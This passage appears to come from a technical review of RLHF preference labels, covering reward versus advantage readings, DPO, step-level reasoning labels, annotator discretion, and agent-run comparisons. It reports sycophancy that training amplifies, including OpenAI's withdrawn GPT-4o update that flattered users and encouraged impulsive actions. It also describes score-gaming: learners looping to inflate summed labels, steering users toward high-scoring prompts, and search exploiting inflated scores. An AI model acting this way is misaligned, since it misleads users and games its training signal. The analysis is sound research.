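Knox and colleagues argue that calling the fitted score a reward makes the standard method inconsistent. Their examples are ChatGPT and Sparrow, chatbots that hold conversations of many turns but are trained as if each reply were a separate task, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each label compares segments of one step, so the partial return is a single reward with no discounting. The fitted function is the same whatever γ is, and the labels give no guidance on which γ to use.
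2. For a fixed reward function, changing γ often changes the best policy. In the Springfield example, guessing is best if γ is below 0.4 and asking is best if it is above 0.4.
3. A designer who calls the score a reward therefore needs a reason for choosing 0, and the published methods don't give one.
4. If evaluators judge by regret, the fitted score is an optimal advantage. The best reply is then the one with the highest score whatever γ is, as with the corridor's optimal advantages.

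The labels, loss and training code are the same under either name. In both cases, the model usually writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives the score only after the last token. Knox and colleagues treat this token-by-token generation as a separate problem because the user doesn't respond between tokens.

The name matters because a designer who thinks the score is a reward might raise γ and add up the scores over a conversation, so that the model learns from long-term results. That is risky because labels that compare replies to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Adding 3 points to every reply to one prompt, and nothing to the replies to another, wouldn't change any predicted choice. But a model trained on the summed scores could learn to steer users towards prompts whose replies happen to score high. Kim and colleagues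 make a similar point about multi-step reasoning, where an amount that depends on the state no longer cancels.

Knox and colleagues suggest instead fitting a true reward function under the regret model, but this requires constant re-estimation, which is still a research challenge for tasks this complex.

Their argument shows that the regret reading is consistent with a γ of 0, but it isn't evidence that annotators judge by regret. The value reading justifies a γ of 0 equally well, and Knox and Stone used it for that purpose in TAMER. If annotators judged each reply on its own, a γ of 0 would reproduce their short-sightedness, and the model would learn to guess which Springfield the user meant instead of asking.

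### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the reward model and fit the language model to the labels directly. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) restate the derivation of DPO and extend it to single tokens.

DPO starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before preference training. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. If the reward r were known, the best policy would be

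π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody could calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for both replies, so it disappears from the difference between them. This is the earlier cancellation again, since β log Z(x) is the prompt's state value under this objective. If y⁺ is the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

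loss = − Σ log logistic( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

It resembles the loss for CPL, except that DPO measures each probability relative to the reference model.

For the token-level version, Rafailov and colleagues take the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. They show that

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

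where s′ is the text with the new token added. The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of that token. The model also has an action-value reading: its logits, the raw numbers it computes before converting them to probabilities, act as Q*, and the conversion removes V*. Adding the same amount to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so preference labels can't separate the two readings at this level either.

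One of their examples is a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, and a simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the summary has to state a salary and a type of position. Each correct detail earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, β is 1, and the reference model chooses between the options at random. With enough comparisons among the four possible summaries, DPO arrives at these probabilities:

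| Detail | Reference model | After training | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38,000 (correct) | 50% | 88% | +0.57 |
| $250,000 (wrong) | 50% | 12% | −1.43 |
| Entry-level (correct) | 50% | 88% | +0.57 |
| Management (wrong) | 50% | 12% | −1.43 |

A fully correct summary scores about 1.1 in total, and one with only the salary wrong scores about −0.9. Their true rewards are 2 and 0, so both totals are too low by about 0.9, the state value of the prompt, but the difference of 2 points is correct. The scores also assign the whole difference to the salary, although every label concerned a complete summary.

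The real experiment had a similar result. After DPO training on human comparisons of summaries, the token scores stood out at the false salary and the false position and changed little elsewhere. But this was an illustration, and Rafailov and colleagues say the idea needs larger studies.

They also tested whether probable replies are good, which should be true if the probabilities encode advantages. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised by 10–15% the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-preferred one. Keeping more than five produced much longer and worse summaries, a sign that the search was finding summaries whose learned scores were mistakenly high.

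*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that a model of preferences between whole replies doesn't capture preferences between partial ones. With limited data, many sets of token scores would fit the same labels.

DPO's success also isn't evidence that people judge by regret. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the Bradley-Terry model in terms of tokens and shows that it is equivalent to the regret model. But regret and partial return coincide when people compare two complete replies to the same prompt, so DPO would learn token advantages even from people who simply added up rewards. Those advantages also cover only what happens up to the end of the reply, so they don't show whether anyone considered the user's next message.

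### Labels for steps of reasoning

When a model solves a problem in several steps, a designer can collect a label for each step. A correctness label marks whether the step is valid, so it is an instruction. A progress label is an advantage because it measures how much the step changed the chance of reaching the right answer.

A program can label a step in a solution automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and measuring how often the answer is right. The share of correct answers is an action value. Kim and colleagues credit Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, with popularizing this approach as a cheap substitute for human labels.

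The example below shows how the three differ for a model that would solve the problem half the time from the start.

| Step | Correctness | Success rate after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a useful substitution | Valid | 80% | +30 points |
| Restates the equation | Valid | 80% | 0 |
| Makes a sign error | Invalid | 20% | −60 points |
| Corrects the error | Valid | 80% | +60 points |

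A learner that adds up correctness labels or success rates can increase its total with a loop here too, by repeatedly restating the equation. Progress labels remove that incentive, as advantages did in the corridor. Success rates are also hard to compare between problems. The chance of success may still be 70% after a serious mistake in an easy problem, while an excellent step in a hard one may raise it only to 30%.

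Unlike correctness labels, progress labels have the weakness of depending on which model finishes the solution. A strong model recovers from most slips, so the sign error would barely change the label, and a weak model may fail with or without the error.

Kim and colleagues object to treating success rates as rewards, because those rates already include an expectation about the rest of the solution. Their method, RePO, replaces DPO's score with one based on regret. They tested it on about 69,000 pairs of complete solutions, each with one right and one wrong answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model that solved 61.2% before this training solved 65.5% after RePO and 56.7% after DPO. But KTO, a method built on a psychological theory of gains and losses, reached 67.4%, so a regret-based score wasn't necessary for a good result.

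In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the ending off correct solutions, including the answer, and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already allows for the uncertainty of an unfinished solution. However, DPO scored 77.3% in their main comparison with the same model and no extra pairs, so much of the gain could be a difference between training runs. The original labels came from checking final answers, and no person judged individual steps, so these results can't show whether people's step labels follow correctness or progress.

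### Guidelines and discretion

Annotators, the people paid to label replies, often work from written guidelines, so their labels may show which reply follows the guidelines better. Such a label is close to an instruction, but a weak one, because the better of two replies can still be wrong. Even when both are wrong, training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the other.

Guidelines also leave much to the annotator's judgment. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of someone who feels tired, can't concentrate and asks why. An accurate reply might list depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, a cautious one might send the person to a doctor, and a soothing one might recommend sleep. An annotator who has been told to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety has to decide which of these comes first. *Principles Do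 Not Apply Themselves* (2026) adds that an annotator who repeatedly favours helpfulness in such cases gives it a priority that the official list of principles may never mention.

Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion in two public datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU). They took 21 principles that an earlier project had gathered from the public, and asked GPT-4o which reply in each pair followed each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured a reply.

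Where the principles agreed on the better reply, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of HH pairs and 14.4% of PKU pairs. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators weren't given the 21 principles as instructions, and a pair can count as agreement when one principle favours a reply and the other 20 are neutral. GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured, and it may have been wrong. According to Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so many of the HH labels were not meant to follow a fixed set of rules.

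Reward models trained on the HH labels went against the agreed principles in 21–23% of pairs, almost as often as the annotators. Training a language model with one of these reward models barely changed how often it went against the principles when asked to choose between replies, from 66% of HH pairs before training to 67% after. What annotators express in their labels can therefore affect the reward model without affecting the final model's judgments.

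### Which features the labels reward

Other researchers use the labels to identify features of the winning replies. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) analysed 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The votes were on creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy, and the paper found no unified preference among them. A reward model that assigns one score to each reply has to average over these differing preferences.

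*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) split a reward model's internal activity into features and compared them with human preferences. Features associated with preferred replies included structured calculation and concern for privacy. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) used a language model to guess the reasons for each label in terms of style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Both methods rely on a language model to describe or guess the features, and neither collects the annotators' own reasons.

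Agreement with the user is the feature that has caused the most trouble. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. The usual check, comparing annotators' choices with each other, may not catch this bias if working conditions push them all in the same direction. The label also doesn't show why an annotator preferred a reply, because it is the same whether the annotator shares the user's mistaken belief or knows better but likes the friendlier reply.

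Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight bias into a large one. In a simple case, the base model endorses the user's false belief in a share p of its replies, and each of those replies scores d points more than any reply that corrects the user. If k measures how strongly training favours high scores, the share after training is

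p exp(kd) / [p exp(kd) + 1 − p]

Suppose d is 0.2, so annotators choose the agreeing reply only 55% of the time. If p starts at 20%, it rises to 23% when k is 1 and to 65% when k is 10. If the base model never agrees with false beliefs, p is 0 and this kind of training can't change it.

Their general result is that sycophancy rises when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can be enough to raise it. In their experiments, score gaps favouring agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. To counter this, they subtract a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the base model.

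### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users of ChatGPT can also give a single reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. There is no second reply for comparison, so the value of the prompt doesn't cancel out. Someone who is enjoying a conversation may approve of a mediocre reply, and someone with an insoluble problem may reject the best reply available. Users also usually rate a reply before finding out whether its advice was any good.

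In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

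Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users enjoy flattery, it will count as an improvement in such a trial, just as it did in training. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy.

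OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This fits Liang and colleagues' evidence from shopping chatbots, whose users were satisfied until they learned how their purchases had turned out.

The episode is still weak evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The company also says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contain useful information, but it is risky to treat them as a measure of how much a reply helped.

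### Conversations and agent runs

The readings differ again when people compare whole conversations or agent runs, in which a model uses tools and changes files. Suppose two agents each tidy a folder. Finishing earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A careless agent skips the backup and finishes in three steps, scoring 7, while a careful agent makes a backup first and finishes in five, scoring 5. Without a backup there is a 10% chance of destroying the files, which would make the total −50, but this time nothing went wrong.

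An evaluator who judges by partial return chooses the careless run 88% of the time. But skipping the backup has an expected return of only 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.3, so its regret is 5 − 1.3 = 3.7. An evaluator who judges by regret chooses the careful run about 98% of the time. Judging by change in expected return gives the same preference as partial return here, because both runs start from the same request and go on to the end. If the recordings stopped partway, these two measures could give different preferences.

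Recent projects collect this kind of comparison, mostly to evaluate models. *PADMÉ* (2026) asks annotators to compare two agent conversations on one named criterion and ignore everything else. Under its instructions, a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one. In *EthicMind* (2026), annotators choose the dialogue they prefer overall, based mainly on emotional quality and ethical appropriateness. Both sets of instructions narrow what annotators report, so the labels can't show how people would weigh decisions against results without them.

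*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) covers cases like the Springfield request, where the assistant has to decide whether to ask a question. It scores the whole dialogue on whether the assistant works out what the user meant and how many turns it takes. Models with similar success rates can get quite different scores, because some ask unnecessary questions or don't stop when they should. The users are simulated, and the paper leaves checking the simulations against real people for future work.

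Nobody appears to have tested whether regret or partial return better explains people's labels of multi-turn conversations or agent runs. Kim and colleagues trained on synthetic preferences between replies, and the language experiment in *SP3O* used an automatic toxicity detector. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected preferences from people, but on tasks involving vans and spaceships. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, preferences over multi-turn interactions are not yet widely used in training.

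A proper test would need tasks with known rewards and known risks, as in the delivery game. Ordinary conversation is difficult to use because qualities such as tact have no known point value. Agent tasks are more promising. A researcher can set a penalty for each step and each lost file, teach annotators those penalties, and show them careless runs that happened to succeed alongside careful runs that took longer.
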